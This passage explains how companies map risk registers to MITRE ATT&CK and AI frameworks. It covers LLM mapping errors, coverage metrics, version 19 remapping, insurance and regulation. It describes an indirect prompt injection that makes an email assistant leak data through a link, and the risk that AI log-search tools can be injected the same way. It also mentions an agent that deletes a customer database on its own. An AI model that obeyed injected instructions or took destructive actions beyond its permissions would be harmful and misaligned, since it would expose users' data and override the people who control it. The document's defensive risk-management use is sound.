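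In Cheng and colleagues' procedure, the model lists each action in the report, software finds the sentences that support it, and the model proposes five possible techniques. A final step checks each technique against MITRE's definition. Without that check, precision fell from 82% to 56%. The procedure cost about 23 cents a report. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the procedure than with a single prompt, apparently because it accepted too many of the proposed techniques. A company should therefore test its own model on a few reports that its analysts have already mapped.

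Ryan and colleagues give examples of typical errors:

| What the report described | Correct technique | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker "staged" ransomware on each machine | Ingress Tool Transfer | Data Staged |
| A method that was probably meant to evade detection of command-line execution | None | Hijack Execution Flow |
| Delivery by email | Phishing | None |

In the first two cases, the model seems to have matched a word in the text to a word in a technique's name. In the third, it missed an inference that most analysts would make.

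Models also confuse neighbouring techniques, and Haque and colleagues give the example of Develop Capabilities (T1587) and Obtain Capabilities (T1588). Only T1588 includes getting access to AI tools, so a model that mixes them up will distort the count of attackers who use AI.

Language models sometimes add techniques that have no basis in the text, as GPT-4 often did in *Kitten or Panda?* (2025). One report included a table listing eight techniques. After the researchers removed the table, GPT-4 returned eleven technique numbers for the report.

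Missing techniques are harder for a reviewer to notice than incorrect ones. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn threat reports into plans for simulated attacks. One plan shared 19 techniques with its report, added 2 and left out 35, which gave it a precision of about 90% and a recall of 35%. A reviewer who checked only the techniques in the plan would have found little wrong.

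When a mapping omits a technique, it can also leave out a defence. Haque and colleagues linked each technique to recommended security controls and counted how many controls would be missed because of the tools' errors. For the SolarWinds attack, even the best methods missed 8 of 35 controls.

An average score doesn't show which mappings are wrong, as *TRACE-CTI* (2026) also notes. For each number a tool suggests, the company should keep the supporting sentence in the evidence column so that a reviewer can check the number in seconds. The reviewer should also read the original report for steps that have no number.

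### What a coverage percentage leaves out

*Coverage* is the share of catalogue techniques for which an organisation has a defence or detection. A risk-assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that some of its customers take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure", which would be a mistake even if every mapping were correct.

The three products in their study had rules for 48% to 55% of the techniques in ATT&CK version 11. When the researchers counted only rules the makers rated high-risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't publish that rating. Companies often give low-rated alerts little attention, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage came from rules whose alerts an analyst might never look at.

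Full coverage isn't a sensible target either. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the products. Virkud and colleagues judged the known detection methods for 21 of these ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Others happen outside the company's computers, such as an attacker reading its social media pages. A vendor could increase a product's nominal coverage by adding bad rules for such techniques.

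One rule rarely catches every way of carrying out a technique. If a rule for T1078 looks for sign-ins from two distant places, the chart would show T1078 as covered, even though the rule would miss an attacker who connects from near the employee's home or logs in with an account stored on a single server.

MITRE regularly tests detection products by imitating real attackers, and the published results show the same problem. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) compares several rounds and finds that products sometimes detected a technique far better in one round than in another, which it attributes to differences in how the attackers carried it out. In a more recent round, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. A good result in that round is evidence that a product detects those two groups' methods, but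 weaker evidence that it detects other groups' methods.

A detection rule can also get worse while its ATT&CK label stays the same. In Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, the rule writers add the labels themselves. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), nobody checks these labels against what the rules detect. Maintainers add exceptions to stop false alarms, and each exception narrows the rule, but the technique still counts as covered.

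Coverage also gives every technique the same weight. Suppose a company faces ten techniques and has rules for nine, so its coverage is 90%. The missing one is T1078, which accounts for 40% of what attackers do, and each rule catches half the uses of its technique. The company then detects:

0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of attackers' actions

These figures are invented, but the gap is easy to produce. Attackers with AI could widen it, because a model lets them try another version of the same technique with little effort. Defenders can automate some of their work too. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes a system that generates variants of existing rules from known attack commands. About 92% of the new rules detected the original behaviour despite changes in technique.

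A test result is more useful in the register than a coloured square on a coverage map. Entry 14 could record that, in a November test, monitoring detected a remote login with a stolen password after ten minutes but missed a login to a local account. That would show the head of IT operations what to fix, which "T1078: covered" doesn't.

### What version 19 does to an older entry

In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics, which caused more trouble than renaming it would have. Stealth kept the old ID, TA0005, although it covers less than Defense Evasion did, and Defense Impairment got a new ID, TA0112.

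MITRE also retired Impair Defenses (T1562). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). MITRE gave the other sub-techniques new numbers under Defense Impairment.

Suppose the company has an entry from January 2026 about an intruder who turns off the malware scanner before copying customer records:

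| Column | Original entry | How version 19 reads it | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | TA0005, Defense Evasion | TA0005, Stealth | TA0112, Defense Impairment |
| Technique | T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools | Retired number | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |

Software can easily flag the retired technique number, but the outdated tactic mapping is more likely to go unnoticed because TA0005 is still a valid ID. A program that fetches current names from MITRE would label the entry "Stealth" without warning, even though turning off a scanner is a clear case of Defense Impairment.

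*The Exclusion Ratchet* measures coverage by technique number because the numbers stay the same when MITRE renames something. This is good practice, but a technique number can also disappear, as T1562 did.

Elastic's software stores a copy of the mapping in each alert, so correcting a rule affects only later alerts. A chart of TA0005 for the whole of 2026 would therefore combine Defense Evasion from the early months with Stealth from the later ones. The count might fall in the summer just because some later alerts were mapped to TA0112 instead. Elastic suggests searching for both IDs, which helps, but this would miss later alerts for the few techniques that MITRE moved to other tactics, such as Execution and Lateral Movement.

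Published findings age in the same way. Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that 84.4% used Defense Evasion, as ATT&CK version 18 defined it. Readers would now take "84.4% used TA0005" to mean Stealth.

The study's other figures give a rough idea of the new shares. Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), which is now under Stealth, appeared in 64.7% of accounts, and T1562 appeared in 54.9%. If we count only techniques that used to be under Defense Evasion, the share for Stealth is between 64.7% and 84.4%, and the share for Defense Impairment is between 54.9% and 84.4%. Many accounts must belong to both:

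64.7% + 54.9% − 84.4% = 35.2%

At least 35.2% of the accounts used both T1027 and T1562, so the 84.4% can't be split into separate shares for the new tactics. Getting an exact figure for each tactic would require recounting the individual accounts. Until then, the safe wording is "84.4% used Defense Evasion, as defined in ATT&CK version 18".

### Remapping the register

For version 19, MITRE published a list of changes for people to read and JSON files that software can process. A company can use them like this:

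1. Save a copy of the register and find out which ATT&CK version each entry uses. If the version column is blank, the entry's date helps. MITRE's *Version History* shows that version 18 was current in January 2026, and it links to older copies of the website, where the team can read the definition that the entry's author probably saw.
2. Compare the register's technique numbers with the change file for each later release, in order. An entry from January needs the changes from 18.1 to 19.0, then from 19.0 to 19.1, and so on up to version 20.
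3. Deal with each change according to its type, as in the table below.
4. Reread every entry that had the old Defense Evasion tactic, and decide whether the attacker is hiding, breaking a defence or doing something that now belongs elsewhere.
5. Look up the defences again for any technique that has changed.
6. Record the old number, the new number, the version and the date.

| Type of change | What it means | What to do |
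|---|---|---|
| Revoked | Another entry replaces this one | Use the replacement if it fits the risk description |
| Deprecated | MITRE has dropped the entry without a replacement | Choose again from the description, or leave the column blank |
| Major version change | The entry's own version goes, for example, from 1.0 to 2.0 | Reread the whole definition |
| Minor version change | The entry's own version goes, for example, from 1.0 to 1.1 | Check what changed |
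| New | The entry wasn't in the previous release | See whether it fits better, as the version 20 prompt-injection techniques do for entry 15 |

Software can do the second step and the simple replacements, but someone still has to read the descriptions. For example, if an author used T1562 for an intruder who switches off a firewall, the standard replacement is T1685, but version 19 has a more specific technique for firewalls, T1686.

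The replacement may also be broader than the original. T1685 includes stopping a security program, preventing its updates and interfering with the records it sends to a monitoring system, according to the full text of the new definition in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. If the response depends on which of these actions the risk involves, the risk description has to specify it.

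The old number is worth keeping because it can't always be recovered from the new one. For example, T1562.001 and T1562.006 both become T1685. The company may also need the old number to search older resources, such as the SP 800-53 mapping for entry 16, which uses ATT&CK version 12.1.

Remapping shouldn't change an entry's likelihood or impact, since the attack is the same under either technique number. If the owner also wants to revise those estimates, a separate edit is better because it lets later readers see whether the risk changed or only its label.

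## How organisations use mapped registers

Technique IDs are most useful to the people who track attacks and test defences. The people who pay for those defences mostly need a monetary figure and a description they can understand. One register can serve both groups if the full entries include the IDs and the summaries leave them out.

### Entry 15, from the analyst to the board

Suppose the company's threat analyst reads a report of a new attack in which a hidden instruction makes an email assistant leak data through a web link. The report lists the technique as T1698, Indirect Prompt Injection. The analyst searches the register for that number and finds entry 15, along with every other entry that relies on the same technique. The analyst adds the case to the evidence column and notes that entry 15 doesn't cover web links yet.

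Engineers who test the defences need more detail than the technique number T1698 provides. The technique covers any instruction hidden in content, and an assistant that ignores a command in the body of an email might still obey one in an attachment. The engineers should copy the attacker's procedure from the analyst's report and record exactly what they sent.

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose four stages of testing for AI tools that write searches of security logs. Testing starts with past data, followed by exercises in which attackers and defenders work together. The tool then runs in shadow mode, beside the normal process but without affecting it, before limited live use. They don't claim to have shown that their design works in production, but the order makes sense for other defences too.

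Suppose the company tests the narrower approval rule for entry 15, which applies only to messages with attachments or new recipients. Replaying last month's mail would show how many requests employees would have to read. Four weeks in shadow mode would cover about 385 outgoing messages but only about three hostile incoming ones, and the assistant would probably not follow the instructions in any of them. The trial would measure the workload well, but to measure protection, the engineers have to send harmless injections themselves.

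Say the assistant follows 20 of these test messages and tries to send data out, and the approval step stops 14. The share of cases in which data can get out then falls from 50% to 15%, instead of the 5% in the register:

40 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.36 losses a year, or $18,000

With only twenty tests, the true share that approval stops could easily be anywhere from 50% to 85%, which gives a residual loss of $9,000 to $30,000.

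The engineers may want an AI tool to search the mail logs for signs of real attacks. De La Cruz and colleagues warn that logs contain text that attackers wrote, such as email subjects and file names, so the tool could be vulnerable to the same injection as the assistant. Read-only access limits the damage, but a badly written search can still expose private data or run up a large cloud bill.

The risk owner must now either accept a loss of about $18,000 a year or pay for a better control. If limiting the assistant to known suppliers would cost another $4,000 a year and reduce the loss to $5,000, it is worth funding. The owner does not need T1698 to make that decision, and having to look it up may lead them to miss the figures that matter. The technique ID is useful here only for finding other entries that the same fix would improve.

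The board sees even less of the entry. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, recommends using the technology risk registers of individual organisations as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The company should drop the technique numbers at this step, because a director can compare $60,000 a year with the cost of a flood or a lawsuit but can't do much with the fact that three entries involve T1698.

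The column for the role of AI is worth keeping because directors are likely to ask about AI, but its total can overstate how much AI adds to the exposure. Suppose entry 14 has an exposure of $200,000 a year, of which $150,000 would remain if no attacker used AI. AI adds $50,000, so reporting the full $200,000 as the cost of AI-enabled attacks would make its contribution look four times as large as it is.

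### Public registers and profiles

Organisations that use AI systems, whether or not they build them, can start their list of risks from the free Deployer AI Risk Register. Its author, Typical-Look-1331, announced it in the Reddit post *Open-source AI security risk register mapped to MITRE ATLAS*. The register has 82 risks in seven families, and its security part has 61 narrower sub-risks based on ATLAS. It links these sub-risks to the OWASP lists for language models and agents, NIST AI 100-2, the EU AI Act and several other frameworks.

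This is a register in a looser sense than NIST's. A company can use it to see that it may need to address prompt injection and to find the cross-references, but a public list can't include how many hostile messages the company receives or who should own the risk. The team behind entry 15 could copy the labels but would still have to write the scenario and estimate the loss.

The cross-references will also go out of date. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy with the same title as AI 100-2, a new publication number and a separate index of attacks on agents. Comments close on 18 December. If NIST adopts the draft, anyone who copied the older NIST labels from the Deployer register will have to check them.

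NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is organised around the 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary guide that many organisations already use. For each outcome, it gives general advice, along with a proposed priority from 1 to 3, sample considerations and references for each of three areas. These areas are *Secure* (protecting the organisation's own AI systems), *Defend* (using AI for defence) and *Thwart* (resisting attackers who use AI).

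One row, for example, covers the services an organisation depends on. Megas and colleagues give it the highest priority under Secure and suggest finding out which business outcomes rely on AI and preparing a backup plan. If an attack forced the imaginary company to switch off its email assistant, somebody would have to answer suppliers by hand, a cost that entry 15 doesn't yet include.

The priorities can't replace a score. They show which parts of a security programme to work on first, but they don't depend on how much a particular company could lose. Megas and colleagues call setting them subjective, and a priority of 3 means "foundational" rather than unimportant. The profile also excludes matters beyond cybersecurity, so entry 17, in which an agent deletes the customer database by itself, has no focus area of its own.

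The profile is still a draft, and its Thwart column did not yet have AI-specific references for several governance outcomes. Participants at a January 2026 workshop brought up the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). NIST held three more working sessions in April and May and has since renamed the project, so someone who searches only for the old name may miss the next draft. On the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

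The AI Defense Matrix is the simplest of these tools. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu designed it as a grid, with eight types of AI asset in the rows and the six CSF functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) in the columns. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser advises security teams to check what they already have in each of the 48 cells.

For entry 15, the company might put the approval rule under Protect in the row for AI traffic, which includes an agent's requests to use tools. If the Detect cell beside it is empty, nobody is watching for requests that get past the rule. The grid also works for entry 17 because it starts from assets and doesn't require an attacker. The agent's permissions belong in the row for agent identities, where an empty Recover cell might prompt someone to ask how the company would undo the agent's actions.

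| Tool | What a row contains | Catalogues and frameworks | D3FEND? | Evidence of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer AI Risk Register | An AI risk and its equivalents in other lists | ATLAS, OWASP, NIST AI 100-2 and others | Not among the listed frameworks | The announcement names no users |
| Cyber AI Profile | A security outcome, with advice and priorities | CSF, SP 800-53, ATLAS, ATT&CK, OWASP and others | Not in the reference list | Industry groups support it, but it is still a draft |
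| AI Defense Matrix | A type of AI asset, with a cell for each CSF function | CSF, with cross-mappings to other AI frameworks | Not mentioned | A catalogue of vendors' products, but no user figures |

The industry support comes from the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, two initiatives of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They told NIST that they favour creating such a profile, but that isn't evidence that their members use the draft. The product catalogue for the AI Defense Matrix shows that the grid is useful for describing what vendors sell, but not how many companies plan their defences with it. A product listed in a cell may also not work well, just as the defence for a "covered" technique may not.

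None of the three includes D3FEND, which is consistent with D3FEND having no links for ATLAS techniques. A company that wants D3FEND identifiers in its AI entries will have to add them itself.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source IBM software that takes a description of how a company plans to use AI, such as "an assistant that reads staff email and sends replies", then estimates the risks and suggests mitigations. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* lists the MIT AI Risk Repository and OWASP's list for language models among the software's sources, but not ATT&CK or D3FEND. The software could help organisations draft scenarios quickly, especially ones without an attacker, but someone would have to review its suggestions as carefully as D3FEND's candidate defences.

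### How Anthropic changed its misuse detection

An AI developer can use a mapping to decide which requests deserve attention. Anthropic did this with its 832 banned accounts. The most widespread tactics, and common techniques such as spearphishing, were poor warning signs because the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used them about equally often.

Other techniques better distinguished the highest-risk accounts. Credential dumping (T1003), remote control of other machines (T1021) and web shells (T1505.003), which are programs that give an intruder continuing access through a web server, were three to five times more common among these accounts than in the whole group. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes, two kinds of automated detector, to catch techniques associated with high risk scores.

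Anthropic is also developing signals for the kind of orchestration seen in the GTG-1002 campaign. ATT&CK has no ID for this orchestration, and the mapping was useful partly because it exposed that gap.

A tester hired to scan a company's network needs the same help as a criminal who scans it without permission, so a technique number can't show whether the user is an attacker. Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware, as soon as someone requests it. Through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, defenders can keep using the models for riskier work that attackers might also do.

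This is good evidence that a mapping can change what a developer does, but much weaker evidence that the changes work, because Guru and colleagues don't report how many more attackers the new detectors catch or how many legitimate users they stop. The detectors may also reflect the risk score's built-in weighting of certain techniques. Next year's counts will be harder to compare with this year's, because if Anthropic looks more closely for T1003, it will find more of it even if attackers use it no more often.

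An ordinary company can't copy this approach directly, but it can use the list of high-risk techniques to decide what to test first.

### What an insurer needs to know

If the company wants to transfer part of a risk to an insurer, it has to find out whether the policy covers the loss. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 threats, mostly from OWASP and MITRE catalogues, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations and then discussed their disagreements. They found a public position for 461:

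| Position | Meaning | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The insurer publicly offers cover for the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | The product neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The wording expressly removes it | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues worked mainly from product pages, press releases, public filings and trade reports, and they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. The 52.7% therefore doesn't mean that insurers would pay just over half of all claims. The researchers say the share would be much smaller if they required evidence from policy wording.

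Entry 15 shows why the wording matters. A standard cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but the email assistant had permission to read the message and send the invoices. Leung and colleagues consider it unsettled whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access. Mapping the attack to T1698 is accurate but does not resolve that question.

Leung and colleagues also examine the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's term for a system that can read private data, receive content from strangers and communicate with the outside. The assistant in entry 15 does all three. None of the 26 products clearly covers or excludes this combination as such. Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance. Employee approval only weakens the third, so an insurer might reasonably charge more for this assistant than for one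 that can't send mail outside.

Losses from the same fraud can fall under different insurance policies. In entry 18, a criminal imitates an account manager's voice. The insurer Coalition offers cover for the cost of responding to a deepfake, but cover for the transferred money may still depend on the wording of a crime policy. The customer's having made the payment complicates the claim further. The company's register could list both losses under the same technique number, T1683.002.

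An exclusion can also be very broad. Leung and colleagues judged that one from the insurer W. R. Berkley removes cover for 39 of the 55 threats from the policies it applies to. A register used for buying insurance should therefore describe the cause of the loss, who loses the money and what the AI system was allowed to do. The technique numbers can go in an appendix, since underwriters do refer to the OWASP and MITRE catalogues. The study's own labels, such as T-02 for indirect prompt injection, look like ATT&CK numbers but are unrelated to them.

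### What regulators require

The EU AI Act requires a documented risk management system for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. It must keep this work up to date throughout the AI system's life. The Act also requires protection against attacks such as data poisoning, but it doesn't name ATT&CK, ATLAS or D3FEND, so a clear written description could meet these requirements without technique numbers.

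A staff email assistant would probably not count as high-risk. For a system that does, a register like the imaginary company's would be incomplete, because its impact column records only the company's own losses. A screening tool that unfairly rejects applicants might harm thousands of people while costing its provider nothing for years. The provider would need to record that harm separately.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is voluntary in the United States, though KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may use it as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care. Even if they do, the profile lists ATT&CK and ATLAS only as example references. Some sector rules, supervisors' guidance and customer contracts may be more specific, so a company should check those that apply to it before treating technique IDs as optional.

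### Whether mapping reduces losses

In a 2020 survey, 57% of respondents thought that ATT&CK helped them find gaps in their security tools, and 45% reported that it worked poorly with their security products. The second figure is plausible, given how differently detection products label the same behaviour. But the survey measured opinions, and it is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's AI agents and ATT&CK's techniques for prompt injection.

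No published study appears to show that organisations with mapped registers lose less than those without them. Companies that map their risks probably also have larger security teams and better backups, so a simple comparison couldn't isolate the effect of mapping. A fairer test would take companies that already keep registers, add technique numbers to some of them at random, and track all the companies' losses for several years. It would need many companies because serious losses are rare.

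A single company can run a more modest check at its annual review by counting the entries in which someone changed a defence, a test or an estimate because of a technique number. Entry 14 would count, because its owner found advice about local accounts through T1078. If 200 entries take ten minutes each to remap after a new ATT&CK release, the work takes about 33 hours. At the $60 an hour used for entry 15, that costs roughly $2,000 per release, or $4,000 a year with two releases. If only five entries changed as a result, the company could reasonably update the numbers for only its largest risks.
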